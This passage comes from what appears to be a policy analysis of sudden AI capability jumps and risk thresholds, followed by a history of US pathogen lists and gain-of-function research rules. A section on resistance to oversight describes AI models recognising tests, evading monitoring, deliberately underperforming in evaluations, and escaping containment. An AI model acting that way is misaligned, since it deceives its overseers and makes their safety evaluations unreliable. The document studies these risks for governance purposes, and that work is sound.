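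This gap is the main reason to doubt that a sudden jump would lead to a sudden attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) stress that information is only an early step, and that an attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. The models they reviewed are long obsolete, but the argument still holds. Even if a chatbot became a much better adviser overnight, its users would still need months of laboratory work.

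Those months help only if defenders can finish their work in that time. A company can restrict its chatbot that quickly. DNA order screening is harder to fix, because many suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and AI can design different sequences that do the same job. A jump in AI's ability to provide hands-on help with lab work would be more worrying than another jump in advice, because it would remove the delay. Anterola and colleagues point to LabOS, which combines AI agents with smart glasses and robots to assist people in the lab.

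Chemical weapons meet fewer of the criteria. Researchers once changed a drug-discovery model to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons. That was a sudden jump in design ability, but someone still has to make and disperse a chemical, and it doesn't spread from person to person. A jump here could cause terrible local harm, but that harm is less likely to grow out of control before anyone can respond.

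### Cyber offence

A model that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them endangers every organisation that uses the software. In the WannaCry attack of 2017, a single leaked tool caused disruption worldwide, which testing the tool alone would not have predicted. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) attributes the disruption to conditions that had little to do with the code, including North Korea's aims, the design of the British health service's computer systems and the maturity of Bitcoin.

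The best recent evidence of a jump comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, completed it in six of ten. The average number of steps completed rose less abruptly, from 16 to 22.

Defenders can use the same model, though. If its developer gives software companies access first, they can find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them, and the jump may leave everyone safer. But a fix protects only the machines it is installed on, and an attacker needs just one unprotected machine. Suddenness therefore adds a great deal of danger if everyone gets the model on the same day, but much less if defenders get it early enough to install the fixes first.

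### Automated AI research

If AI systems do most AI research, new models may arrive sooner, which would shorten the warning time for every other capability. In the worked example, halving the doubling time reduced warning time more than a one-doubling jump did. Faster progress could also make new models harder to understand, which would increase the risk of losing control of them.

Anthropic's acceleration since late 2025 may be an early sign that machine labour is speeding up research. But a large supply of machine labour may not produce results at once. Pruet and colleagues estimated that America's AI chips could produce several times the text of all the books ever written in a day, but this had not changed the foundations of national power. If experiments and computing power limit research in the same way, research will accelerate gradually, and companies will see the change in their own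 figures. There is still a strong case for monitoring, because even gradual acceleration disrupts plans that assume the old pace.

### Resistance to oversight

A model that can recognise tests, hide what it is doing or evade monitoring could act against its developer's wishes for some time before anyone noticed. Mitre describes an extreme case, in which an AI with advanced programming skills escapes the systems that contain it and operates across the internet on its own.

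A model that can evade monitoring but has no tendency to do so harms nobody, so not every jump in this ability should be treated as an emergency. But unlike the other capabilities, this one can make scores in other areas unreliable, because a model that can tell when it is being tested can hold back in biology or hacking too. Anterola and colleagues mention a possible case. In Anthropic's trials of biological assistance, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, which could be chance or could mean that the model recognised the trial and underperformed. If models can hold back in this way, the time between tests is no longer a useful input to the warning-time formula, because a test may not reveal that the threshold is near.

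### Mass manipulation

A government or political movement could use AI to produce persuasive messages for millions of people, each adapted to its reader. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national-security figures, some of whom feared that governments would use AI to push a population towards war. These fears are informed, but the interviews didn't measure how much AI changes people's minds.

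OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, and critics dispute that choice. But there is a good case that a sudden jump in persuasive ability would usually matter little strategically. A persuasive message has to reach people and compete for their attention, and political loyalties usually change slowly, so governments, journalists and platforms would normally have time to notice a campaign. The exception is a short, decisive period, such as the last days before an election or a military crisis, when a false story may affect the outcome before anyone can correct it.

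### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear powers deter attack by keeping some weapons where an enemy can't destroy them, mainly on submarines and mobile launchers. The fear of retaliation also limits how far one state can bully another, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a large lead in AI could end this protection by the mid-2030s. In its scenario, AI takes over most of the engineering work in the arms industry, and the leading state's costs fall by a factor of ten. That state can then afford enough radar satellites to find mobile launchers and the surface wakes of moving submarines, lasers that detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. To disarm a rival, it must also destroy the missile silos, prevent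 a launch during the attack, intercept any missiles that survive and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Whether a missile defence is worth building depends largely on cost. If a missile costs $1 million, the defence is not worth building with interceptors that cost $10 million each, but it is with interceptors that cost $100,000.

Pimpale's own figures make the tenfold saving look optimistic. At two space-launch companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending, and building and launching account for the other 31% to 51%. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper manufacturing and materials. Pimpale thinks this is possible because many parts are expensive for reasons other than their materials. For example, a device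 that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand.

Others doubt that better AI would expose the weapons at all. An article in Lawfare notes that physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise travels through churning seawater, no matter how well the sound is analysed. The 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, adds that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time, and that decoys, tunnels and camouflage can protect mobile missiles. Militaries are also slow to adopt new technology, and former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that this would matter more than the technology itself.

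These objections are especially strong against a sudden change, because a state can't build and launch a large satellite network overnight, and rivals would see it happening. But Pimpale argues that rivals may react before the network is finished. A state that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to build more weapons, to launch at the first sign of attack or to sabotage its rival's AI projects. It also has reason to act early, since a large enough lead might be impossible to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, goes further. As Pruet and colleagues summarise it, the prospect of one state becoming dominant, or of a state losing control of its AI, would be so threatening that it calls for a new security regime. Contributors to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether the greatest risks come from the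 ambiguous period before AGI. If they do, a jump in general AI ability could be destabilising even if the ocean remains opaque.

Two routes to a nuclear crisis do not require new satellites. The first is a cyberattack. According to Lawfare's article, nuclear weapons are not networked, but an attacker might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. The second is haste, because armed forces that rely on AI for speed may have less time to check whether a warning is real. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how war could then result from automated systems and hurried people reacting to each other, without any machine deciding to start one. A sudden jump would matter most for these two routes, because software can change much faster than a satellite fleet.

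### Turning importance into a threshold

Once a capability is known to matter, the next question is how much of it is too much. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from an acceptable level of risk. Under British nuclear regulation, for example, a yearly chance above one in 10,000 that a plant kills a member of the public is unacceptable, and a chance below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warn that such limits tempt companies to produce low estimates of risk.

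Anterola and colleagues try to work out such thresholds for AI. For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate what AI adds for each kind of attack, add up the results, and adjust for who can use the model. A model that anyone can use online counts as 1, for example, and one that anyone can download counts as 2.

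#### Cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of harm a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts and that 60% of these would succeed, as in the simulated network, which would add $12 billion of harm.

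The added harm across all ten kinds totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone online can use the model. Filters reduce it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers reduces it to $0.32 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the billion-dollar figure in the state laws, which applies to a single incident rather than a year's total. To meet that standard, access restrictions would have to reduce the risk of open access by about 98.5%.

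They say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions and that they ignore the help AI gives defenders. The total also hardly depends on advanced hacking skill, which is a bigger problem for anyone looking for jumps. About $50 billion comes from phishing and other routine crime, and the method gives that much even for a model that never completes the simulated attack. The billion-dollar alarm would therefore have gone off long before Mythos. Advanced hacking adds only about $18 billion, and that figure is shaky. When the paper multiplies the chances of success at each stage of a similar attack, it gets 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

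They propose a threshold that doesn't rely on these sums. A model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would therefore have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts.

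False alarms are tolerable in a safety rule, but the lack of warning is more serious because a model that triggers the rule can already do what the rule is meant to guard against. The average number of steps would give earlier warning. It rose from 11 with Opus 4.5 to 16 with Opus 4.6, even though both models failed every attempt.

#### Biological attacks

For biology, the same method gives no threshold yet. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them or succeed. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection. Existing tests mostly cover choosing and enhancing the pathogen, where models already do well. The method still lacks estimates of how much AI helps with obtaining materials, preparing the pathogen for use and delivering it.

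These gaps matter because the chances of completing each stage multiply. If an attacker has a 1% chance of delivering the pathogen, perfect advice on every other stage can't raise the overall chance above 1%. But attackers may have several ways to complete a stage. If three independent routes each work 20% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one succeeds, so an estimate based on a single route could be much too low.

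In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research group GovAI, Righetti (2025) uses judgement to fill such gaps for one narrow case, in which up to five people engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The report combines estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how likely an outbreak is to take hold and how many people it would kill. The report estimates that, without further help from AI, the chance of such an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, with 2,000 expected deaths a year. The deaths figure is an average over possible futures, and in most years no attack would succeed.

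Righetti then supposes that AI passes two thresholds, enabling an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months and helping them write an attack plan that experts rate as satisfactory. On these assumptions, the yearly chance rises to about 1% and expected deaths rise to 14,000, before any safeguards. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths would be about 50,000.

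Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimate and gave their own.

| Median expected deaths a year | Without the AI help | With it (90% range) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 12,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 6,000 |
| The six experts alone | 5,000 | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 2,000 |

Righetti and the experts differ sixfold on the part due to AI, which is the part a threshold for AI depends on. The totals are similar, and Righetti considers the reviewers' answers broadly similar to the report's. Subtracting medians is a crude way to estimate the AI part, but the disagreement is probably real, especially since the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered.

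These figures also give a rough estimate of the harm caused by suddenness itself. If safeguards arrive 1.8 months late, as in the worked example, and would have removed all the added risk, the delay adds about 1,800 expected deaths on Righetti's figures and 300 on the experts'. The true toll of a short delay is probably lower, because safeguards are imperfect and making a virus takes time. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the delay never ends, and the full yearly figure applies.

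#### Automated AI research

Nobody can list all the ways faster AI research might cause harm, so Anterola and colleagues set a limit on the pace of progress, chosen to fit what the leading companies have already promised. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year, which is one extra year. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, that is 15 months of progress in three, which is also one extra year. The proposed limit is therefore at least five times the earlier pace for at least three months, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index or something similar.

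They try it on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. The score rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, well short of five times. This exceeded the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, but only over about four months, and that threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused the acceleration.

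Outsiders can easily check the proposed rule, unlike most company thresholds. It also doesn't require proof that AI caused the acceleration, which is sensible because faster progress leaves less time to prepare whatever the cause. But it measures only models that already exist, and its limit is too high. Progress at four times the trend would never trigger it, although one year at that pace would bring three extra years of progress, three times the extra progress that Anthropic's threshold requires.

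## How did biosecurity first decide what to list?

Governments and scientists have defined dangerous biology by purpose, by organism and by kind of experiment. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents that serve no peaceful purpose, without naming any. American law and the export rules of about forty countries list specific organisms and toxins. In 2004, a committee of American experts proposed reviewing seven kinds of experiment, whatever organism they involved.

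### Banning a purpose

The Convention took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Convention also prohibits making and keeping them. So far, 190 states have ratified it, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

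Under the definition in Article I, which NTI reproduces, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. To apply this test, a government has to ask what someone holds, how much of it, and why. A vaccine maker may keep enough anthrax bacteria to test its product, but a stock of the same bacteria a thousand times larger would need some other explanation.

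Article I names no organism, so it doesn't go out of date, and the ban already covers viruses that nobody has made yet. In 1986, the members declared that the ban applied to genetic engineering, without needing to amend the treaty. Delegates to the BWC Seventh Review Conference worked from a later declaration that the ban covers natural and artificial agents and their components, whether they affect people, animals or plants.

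Purposes are hard to inspect, though. Much of the equipment in a weapons programme would look the same in a vaccine factory, and the Convention has no inspectors. In the 1990s, members began negotiating an inspection system and drafting a list of agents for it, but the talks failed in 2001.

The purpose test doesn't give early warning either, because it applies equally to weapons that are easy to make and those that are impossible to make. Somebody has to follow the science separately. The members decided in 2022 to develop a mechanism for doing so, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) shows that they were still working on it.

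### Naming organisms

A customs officer can check whether a shipping form names a controlled organism, but can't judge the buyer's purpose from it. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, relies on this kind of check. Australia proposed the group in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from ordinary commercial suppliers. Members agree on common lists of goods that need an export licence, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply go to another. They added biological agents in the early 1990s, and the lists also cover some laboratory and factory equipment. The lists are not binding in international law, and each country applies them through its own rules.

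Export controls did not cover domestic buyers. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from an American supplier in May 1995. He used a fake laboratory letterhead, and the supplier shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he rang to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. Buying them was not illegal, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. A 1989 US law made it a crime to possess a pathogen for use as a weapon, but prosecutors would have had to prove that purpose.

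Federal officials then reviewed the existing rules. They found restrictions on pathogens that threatened crops and livestock but nothing similar for those that threatened people. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the remedy, and Congress adopted its framework in April 1996. The new law told the health department (HHS) to list agents that could pose a severe threat to public health. HHS had to consider three things:

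- the effect of infection on human health
- how contagious the agent is, and by what routes
- whether effective vaccines and treatments exist

The agents on this list are called select agents. According to Morse, the drafters based the list on the Australia Group's. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) counts 46 entries in the first version. The microbiologists' professional society asked more than 11,000 members to comment on the draft rules, and officials adopted many of their suggestions. Congress also required that the agents remain available to legitimate researchers and teachers.

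The rules took effect in April 1997 and covered only transfers. A laboratory that already had a listed organism could keep it without telling anyone. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to several addresses. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI asked which laboratories held the bacterium, but the government could name only those that had sent or received it since April 1997.

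Congress passed two laws in response. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the Convention's test part of criminal law. It became a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. Congress exempted organisms in their natural surroundings, such as plague bacteria in a wild rodent. The Act also barred certain people, including fugitives and convicted felons, from possessing anything on the select agent list. A second law, in 2002, required every laboratory that possessed a listed agent to register and extended the system to animal and plant diseases.

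The list grew to more than 80 entries, according to Anderson's short article *Deadly Selections* in *The Scientist*. Much of the growth came from this wider remit. In the version that Morse prints, 21 entries belong to the Department of Agriculture alone, including African swine fever and several crop diseases.

### Reviewing the list and adding a top tier

The 2002 law requires a review of the list at least every two years. Experts from several government agencies advise on changes. HHS and the Department of Agriculture then publish a proposal, collect public comments and issue a final rule. The criteria are much the same as in 1996, with the needs of children and other vulnerable people added. HHS may also consider anything else it thinks relevant.

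The reviews have relied on experts to rank the agents. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, report that officials had not extended the ranking widely to unlisted pathogens because doing so would have given the experts too much extra work. A review limited mostly to listed agents is unlikely to find unlisted ones that should be added.

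Pillai and colleagues tried a more systematic method, scoring 73 listed and unlisted pathogens on 15 criteria. The results largely matched the official list. But whatever cutoff they used, some pathogens scored close to it, so a modest change in the criteria's weights could move those pathogens on or off the list. The 13 experts they consulted disagreed about the weights. Ten put the fatality rate first, but the experts' rankings of the other criteria varied so much that the researchers sorted the criteria into broad groups instead of ranking them.

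The reviews can also take much longer than two years. APHIS (2020), the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, asked for comments in March 2020. HHS and the department published their proposals in January 2024, and the changes took effect in January 2025. The changes removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. APHIS (2024) explained that the five posed little risk to animal health or the economy because modern farming made them unlikely to spread.

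Public comment made some difference. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) records that HHS dropped a plan to relax the rules for bacteria that make botulinum toxin. Some entries that officials had once wanted to remove also stayed on the list. Pillai and colleagues name the Pasteur strain of anthrax as one, and it is still in the program's *HHS USDA Select Agents and Toxins List* (2025).

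By 2008, the list had 79 entries and did not separate the most dangerous agents from the rest. That year, the FBI identified its suspect in the anthrax letters as an army laboratory scientist with authorised access. President Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009. In July 2010, President Obama told the agencies to rank the agents, consider shortening the list and set physical security standards for the most dangerous ones, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's official history, *Bioterrorism*.

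The resulting rule of October 2012 cut the list to 66 agents and placed 13 in a new top tier, Tier 1. Tier 1 agents carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe damage to the economy, vital infrastructure or public confidence. Officials judged candidates on twenty criteria. Laboratories that hold a Tier 1 agent must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, install extra barriers and intrusion alarms, and train staff every year to recognise threats from colleagues. The tier let regulators apply the strictest rules to a few agents while still controlling the rest.

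Wells and colleagues point out that the government published criteria for entering Tier 1 but none for leaving it. Its membership has changed only twice, with one addition in 2017 and another, Nipah virus, in the 2024 revision.

### Ranking agents for public health

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a different reason to make a list. In 1999, Congress made it the lead agency for public health planning against biological attacks, so it needed to know which medicines to stockpile and which diseases laboratories should learn to recognise. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes how the CDC chose what to list.

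On 3 and 4 June 1999, the CDC brought together infectious disease specialists, public health officials, intelligence experts and police. They started from existing lists, including the select agent list, the Australia Group's list, an American military list and one from the Convention's inspection talks. The select agent list came from the Australia Group's, so the lists were not independent, and an early choice could easily pass from one to the next.

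The participants judged each agent in four areas: illness and death, the potential to reach large populations, public fear, and the need for special preparations. CDC staff then looked for objective measures in each area and gave ratings from 0 to three plus signs. Rotz and colleagues use smallpox and brucellosis, the disease that *Brucella* causes, as examples.

| What the CDC rated | Smallpox | Brucellosis |
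|---|---|---|
| Illness | + | + |
| Death | ++ | + |
| Production and distribution on a large scale | + | ++ |
| Spread from person to person | +++ | 0 |
| Public fear | +++ | + |
| Special preparations needed | +++ | ++ |
| **Category** | **A** | **B** |

Smallpox kills about 30% of untreated patients, and brucellosis at most 2%. Smallpox also spreads between people, and preparing for it would require making more vaccine. Brucellosis rated higher than smallpox only for production and distribution.

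Category A contained six diseases or groups of diseases, including anthrax, plague and Ebola, that could cause mass casualties and mostly needed broad preparations. Category B agents would generally cause less illness and death. Category C covered agents that did not seem a high risk yet but might become one. The CDC planned no specific measures for these and relied on better general detection of unexplained illness.

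The CDC assigned the categories by overall judgement, not by adding up the plus signs, but the totals show how close some decisions were. Tularemia, a bacterial disease, has ten plus signs and is in Category A, while glanders, which mainly affects horses, has nine and is in Category B. Without the rating for public fear, both have nine. Fear is a sensible criterion for an agency that must plan for crowded hospitals, but it matters less when deciding who may store a culture. The regulators later put the glanders bacterium in Tier 1.

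The European Medicines Agency, which advises on treatments, sorted the agents by whether a treatment exists. Its top category contains the CDC's classic threats plus glanders, brucellosis and two others, according to *Epidemiology of Pathogens Listed as Potential Bioterrorism Agents, the Netherlands, 2009‒2019*. Nipah virus, now in the American Tier 1, is in the agency's third category because there is no specific treatment to recommend.

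An agent's rank could also change even if the agent did not, because the ranking was based on how much work remained as well as how dangerous the disease was. Rotz and colleagues therefore expected smallpox to drop in priority once the country had enough vaccine.

The CDC ranked agents by their consequences alone because it had no information about which ones an attacker was more likely to use. It excluded genetically engineered organisms because nobody could predict their characteristics well enough to plan specific measures against them.

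### Naming kinds of experiment

Three published experiments soon drew attention to what scientists could do with viruses in the laboratory. *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* (Kelle and Dando, 2026), a history of US policy on research that gives viruses new or stronger traits, describes the experiments and the official response.

In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported that they had altered the mousepox virus and found, to their surprise, that it killed even mice vaccinated against the original. They published their full methods, and critics worried that someone might try the same with smallpox. In 2002, another team reported building poliovirus from synthesised chemicals, and press reports suggested that terrorists could now make any virus by ordering supplies. The third study, also from 2002, compared how the smallpox virus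 and the much milder vaccine virus weaken the human immune response, and offered a possible reason why smallpox is so deadly.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, asked a committee of 17 American experts to consider the problem. Most came from biotechnology and the life sciences. In 2004 the committee published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the biologist Gerald Fink.

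The committee was not especially alarmed by any of the three studies. It argued that scientists could have predicted the mousepox result and that publishing it alerted others to the danger. Scientists had known since 1981 that poliovirus could be synthesized, the method was laborious, and the virus it produced was weak. The smallpox study might help researchers find treatments.

Even so, the committee recommended expert review of seven kinds of experiment, namely those that would:

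- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful
- help a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape detection
- make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon

Because these categories describe results, an experiment can qualify even if its organism is not on any list. Mousepox does not infect people, so it would not belong on a list of human pathogens, but the Australian result clearly fits the first category.

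But reviewers have to foresee the result. The mousepox team did not expect theirs, so they would have had little reason to ask for a review. The committee may be right that others could have predicted it, but they would have had to see the plan. The committee's second safeguard, asking journals to consider security before publishing, could catch an unexpected result, but only after the experiment.

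The committee wanted scientists to run most of this system themselves. It proposed building on local committees that already checked the safety of genetic engineering at institutions with federal research funding. It also called for a national advisory board, which the government created. In 2007, the board proposed that lead researchers be the first to assess their own projects, and that science should normally proceed and be published without restriction. The committee had also recommended teaching scientists about misuse, because few knew enough to judge it. Kelle and Dando report that American scientists still receive no systematic training in the subject.

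### How the approaches compare

| | Convention | Select agents and Australia Group | Fink report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Agents without a peaceful purpose | Named organisms, toxins and some equipment | Seven kinds of experiment |
| **Clarity** | Clear principle, hard cases | High | Depends on predicting results |
| **Enforcement** | Difficult without inspectors | Licences, registration, inspections | Mostly voluntary |
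| **New threats** | Covered at once | Covered once someone adds them | Covered if someone foresees them |
| **Main influences** | Governments | Security agencies, scientists, farming and trade officials | Life scientists |

Named lists are the clearest, but a name alone is often not enough. The American rules exempt mild strains of some viruses and small amounts of some toxins. The 2024 revision raised the exempt amount of one group of toxins from 100 to 200 milligrams. Regulators therefore still have to consider types and quantities, as the Convention does, but they decide in advance, so a laboratory can look up the answer.

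Categories of experiment are much harder to apply. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that biosafety officers at an October 2024 workshop said they could not tell which research a new federal policy based on such categories covered. The policy's replacement drew complaints about vague wording in 2026, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

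Listing agents by name also makes enforcement easier. American inspectors can arrive unannounced, the FBI checks everyone who works with a listed agent, and violations can lead to fines or prosecution. The Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* reported in 2020 that there had been no confirmed thefts from registered laboratories since 2003. That is encouraging, but the programme was reporting on its own work, and its record excludes anyone who never registered. Wells and colleagues note that the government cannot evaluate how much the rules reduce the risk.

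A purpose test and a list can each cover cases the other misses. Under the 2001 law, someone who makes a dangerous new virus for no peaceful reason commits a crime even if the virus isn't on any list. A laboratory with a listed virus has to register however good its reasons are, which gives inspectors something to check before anyone does harm.

The people who drew up each category also shaped what it did not restrict. The Convention's members gave up weapons but kept vaccines and defensive research. The Australia Group's members wanted to stop weapons programmes without blocking ordinary trade. The select agent rules followed two crimes and deal mainly with who may hold dangerous material, which is what police need to know. Microbiologists accepted those controls but made sure they could still get the material for research.

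Scientists had the most influence over the Fink report. Kelle and Dando argue that this led the committee to interpret worrying experiments too generously and to favour self-regulation. The committee's instructions, which were to reduce the threat of biological weapons without holding back biotechnology, encouraged the same choices. Its members understood the experiments better than most critics and gave serious reasons for publishing the mousepox result. But most of them were also judging how much freedom their own profession should have. In 2007, the advisory board they had called for went further and proposed that whoever wanted to do an experiment should make the first assessment of it.

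## Why were the rules on dangerous pathogen research rewritten so often?

Between 2012 and 2026, the US government issued eight policies, pauses and orders on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Most were prompted by an accident, a pandemic or a public dispute. The rules were also easy to replace, because most were conditions attached to federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that such policies lack the force of law and generally don't reach privately funded research. By contrast, the select agent rules, which are based on acts of Congress, have kept the same basic structure since 2002.

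| Date | What prompted it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Bird flu papers | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins |
| Early 2013 | Bird flu papers | Funding for research with H5N1 bird flu |
| September 2014 | Follow-up to the 2012 policy | The 2012 list, with new duties for universities |
| October 2014 | Laboratory accidents | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
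| 2017 | Review held during the pause | Any enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| May 2024 | COVID-19 | Two categories, one with a longer list and one without a list |
| May 2025 | New president, COVID-19 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research", suspended |
| July 2026 | The 2025 order | The same term, redefined and banned from federal funding |

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Their work brought the term "gain-of-function research" into public debate. The term means research that gives an organism new or stronger traits, and most such research is harmless.

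H5N1 was an alarming choice of virus. It hardly ever passed from person to person, but it killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). One estimate of the death rate for COVID-19 in the United States is 1.1%.

Supporters of the experiments argued that flu viruses mutate constantly, so it is better to learn in advance which mutations to look for and which vaccines to prepare. They also argued that other methods can suggest that a wild virus might cause a pandemic, but only altering the virus can prove it. Critics replied that an escaped virus could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that someone could use the published papers to start one deliberately. They thought scientists could learn much of this from weakened strains or computer models.

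The national advisory board that the Fink committee had proposed now had to advise whether to publish the papers. Kelle and Dando report that a committee of the board first recommended removing the details that would most help someone misuse the work. It reversed itself after the teams revised their papers, voting unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both appeared in 2012.

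Casadevall and Imperiale, two scientists who later reviewed the episode, noticed that the board's discussion had shifted from deliberate misuse, which it was responsible for assessing, to accidental release. To estimate the chance of misuse, the board needed to know what hostile people intended, and that information was not always available. Both teams had also finished their experiments before the board considered their papers, so it could advise only on what to publish.

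The researchers stopped this kind of work voluntarily for most of 2012. They resumed in January 2013, according to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### A list of fifteen agents

On 29 March 2012, the government announced a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. Akst reported in *Risky Research Review* that federal agencies had to review every project they funded or planned to fund on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. A project needed special oversight if it used one of the 15 and involved one of seven kinds of experiment, which closely resembled the seven in the Fink report.

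Requiring both conditions made the policy easy to apply, because a researcher could rule out most projects by checking the list. But it also left a large gap. A repeat of the mousepox experiment would have escaped review because mousepox was not among the 15 agents on the list.

In early 2013, the health department (HHS) added seven criteria for funding H5N1 research. One was that no safer method could answer the same question. Another was that the virus to be made could also evolve naturally. The policy analyst Epstein, whom Kelle and Dando quote, calls this latter requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. If nature is very unlikely to produce a virus, making it risks a pandemic to prepare for a disease that would probably never have appeared.

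In September 2014, the government gave universities their own duties under the DURC policy but kept the policy's list at 15 agents and toxins. Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) noted that the list omitted the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases that had emerged since 2002. Moritz, who dealt with the rules at one university, guessed that the government would eventually expand the list, and that university was already looking at agents outside it.

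### Accidents and a funding pause

A month later, the government stopped new funding for some work on SARS and MERS viruses. The immediate cause was a series of accidents at its own laboratories that summer. In June, dozens of CDC employees may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room at NIH. News then broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus.

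The argument for allowing the bird flu experiments relied on the assumption that well-run laboratories could contain the resulting viruses. These accidents didn't involve those experiments, but they cast doubt on that assumption because two of the country's leading health agencies had lost track of pathogens.

The October 2014 pause applied to projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It exempted tests on natural viruses unless they were likely to have the same effect. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought were affected.

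The government used the pause to reconsider which experiments it should fund. The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani predicted that a rigorous, impartial comparison of risks and benefits would show that the flu experiments were unjustifiable. They also expected safer methods to do more for vaccines and surveillance. Casadevall, however, told the advisory board that the H5N1 result was very valuable because it suggested that a human pandemic could follow if the same mutations arose naturally.

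Other researchers doubted that any such comparison could settle the matter. No one knows how often pathogens escape, because laboratories report accidents to different bodies or to nobody outside the institution. People also differ over how much risk is acceptable. Defenders of the method answered that other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

### The 2017 framework and its four reviews

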